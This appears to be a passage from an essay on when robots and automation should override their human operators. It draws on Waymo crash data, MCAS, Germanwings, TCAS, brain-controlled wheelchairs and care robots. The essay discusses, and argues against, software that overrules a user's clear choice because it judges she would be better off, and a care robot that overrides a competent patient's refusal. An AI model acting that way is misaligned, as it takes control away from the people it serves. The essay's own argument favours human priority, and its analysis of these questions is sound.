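Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that the company's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January of that year. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of street. In Waymo's later count, which covered 127 million miles to September 2025, the reduction in crashes with serious injuries was about 90%.

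These are large differences, but the company produced the comparisons itself, and the human crash rates depend on estimates of how many crashes go unreported. The data also can't yet show much about deaths. In the United States, crashes kill about 1.26 people per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive nearly 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

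The figures also don't test the ranking, because they compare robotaxis and their remote staff with ordinary drivers rather than a car that may reject advice with one that must obey it. To test the ranking, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars reject advice and whether the car or the staff member turns out to be right.

A robot that performs well on average can still make a particular kind of decision badly. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A safer ranking gives both the worker and the software a veto over passing a stopped school bus, although waiting cars can obstruct the road, as they did in the San Francisco power cut.

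### When the command is noisy

Software for a brain-controlled device, like a surgical robot's tremor filter, may have to change a command to carry out what the person wants. Suppose a wheelchair user is at a fork where the left branch leads to a broom cupboard, and people in her position want to go left only 5% of the time. A decoder that distinguishes left from right with 80% accuracy registers "left". The chance that she really wants to go left is

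(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

If the wheelchair ignored this reading, it would usually do what she wants, but it would take her the wrong way when she does need a broom. If she keeps trying and the decoder's errors are independent, the probability that she means it rises to 46% after two matching readings and 77% after three. A designer can therefore filter out a single odd reading but let a repeated command override the robot, which MCAS did not allow. If the user has a more reliable way to stop the chair, such as a switch by her cheek, that command should bypass the filter.

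Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, argue that the right amount of filtering depends on what the device does. For movement, choosing the goal matters most. Someone who wants a cup of tea may not care which path the robotic arm takes to the cup. For speech, the user also needs control over the process, because people often begin a sentence before choosing all the words. There may be no finished sentence in the user's mind to check the output against.

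A language model that fills gaps with likely words would make such a device faster and usually more accurate, but would tend to remove a user's odd turns of phrase. Maslen and Rainey would give up some efficiency to keep them. They also distinguish responsibility for an utterance from ownership of it. A user may have helped cause a sentence that doesn't represent her, and whether she owns it depends on whether she endorses what it expresses. Showing her the words before the device voices them would let her reject them, but would slow the conversation.

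Filtering serves the user's priority if it is used to work out what she means. If the software has clearly identified the broom cupboard as her destination but takes her elsewhere because it calculates that she would be better off, it has overruled her. Tamburrini (2009), in *Brain to Computer Communication*, argued that shared control and the mutual adaptation of user and machine raise distinctive questions about autonomy and responsibility. As the software and the user adapt to each other, it becomes harder to tell whether it is interpreting her commands or overruling them. Engineers could check by asking users afterwards what they had intended, especially when they had made an unusual choice.

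### Dangerous operators and suspicious robots

Sometimes the operator intends to cause harm. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The limits on the Airbus's controls didn't stop him, because he flew within them. The door lock, which airlines had strengthened to keep out hijackers, gave whoever was in the cockpit priority over the crew outside.

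Automatic ground-collision avoidance would rescue an unconscious pilot even if pilots could override it. To stop someone like the Germanwings co-pilot, who crashed his plane deliberately, the system would have to work without an override. But a faulty sensor would then make it extremely dangerous. Faulty sensors contributed to two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX in less than two years of service. During the 2010s, airlines made more than 300 million flights, and investigators attributed two crashes to deliberate acts by pilots, or roughly one in every 150 million flights. A system without an override would probably do more harm than good if its own faults caused fatal crashes more often than that.

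The override could instead require two people, but then one of them might be locked out or unconscious when the system malfunctions. After Germanwings, European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit and later strengthened psychological assessment and support for pilots. These measures are imperfect, but they don't create a new way for software to crash an aircraft.

It would be even riskier for the robot to judge the pilot's motives. Suppose a program flagged every malicious pilot and wrongly flagged only one flight in 100,000. It would still flag about 1,500 innocent crews for each guilty pilot. A crew struggling with an emergency might look especially suspicious. TCAS and ground-collision avoidance don't need to judge motives, because they respond to another aircraft or to the ground. Wherever possible, an exception to human priority should depend on a physical danger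 that engineers can measure.

Robots in homes may have to respond to people's choices more directly. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider a care robot whose user refuses medication, so respecting her choice conflicts with preventing harm. They have people decide in advance what the robot should do, taking into account how urgent the medication is, and the robot only carries out that rule. The people setting the rule are asked to imagine that they don't know their own place in society, so any of them might be the patient.

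That is better than leaving the robot to improvise a moral judgement, but fair-minded strangers can't consent for her. If she is competent to refuse, the robot should accept her refusal even if the medication is critical. It could tell her about the danger and, if she had agreed to this beforehand, call a nurse. If she is confused or unconscious, there is a much stronger case for following a plan she made earlier. A person who knows her should judge whether she is competent, and the robot can't conclude that she isn't just because she has made a dangerous choice.

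### Who made the exception?

Townsend and colleagues' robot follows a human decision even when it acts against a human command. TCAS arguably does the same, since states agreed to rank it above controllers. On this reading, the human-first rule still holds, but gives priority to the people who set the ranking rather than the person at the controls.

This risks making the rule meaningless. People decide to install every robot, so if that decision were enough to satisfy the rule, no robot could break it. Even MCAS would count as giving humans priority, because managers at Boeing had approved it.

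The higher-level reading is reasonable only if the people who lose authority know about the exception, the people with a claim to decide have had a say, and someone can still withdraw the exception. TCAS does fairly well on this test. Pilots train to follow it, their federation supports the rule, and governments can amend it. Pilots also keep some judgement, because they may depart from an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. Passengers have no direct say, so regulators have to act for them. MCAS fails the test because pilots could not prepare for the exception or object to it.

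The case for an exception to human priority is stronger when it binds the person who made it. A wheelchair user who knows that her medication makes her drowsy might set a low speed limit for the evening. The limit would protect her less if she could cancel it instantly, so she could choose a ten-minute delay before any change takes effect, and a different rule for emergencies. She would then keep control of her own chair, which she would lose if she could never cancel the limit.

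The power to withdraw an exception also has to be used in time. After the Lion Air crash, regulators had more than four months to ground the 737 MAX or disable MCAS. They issued instructions to pilots instead, and most regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.
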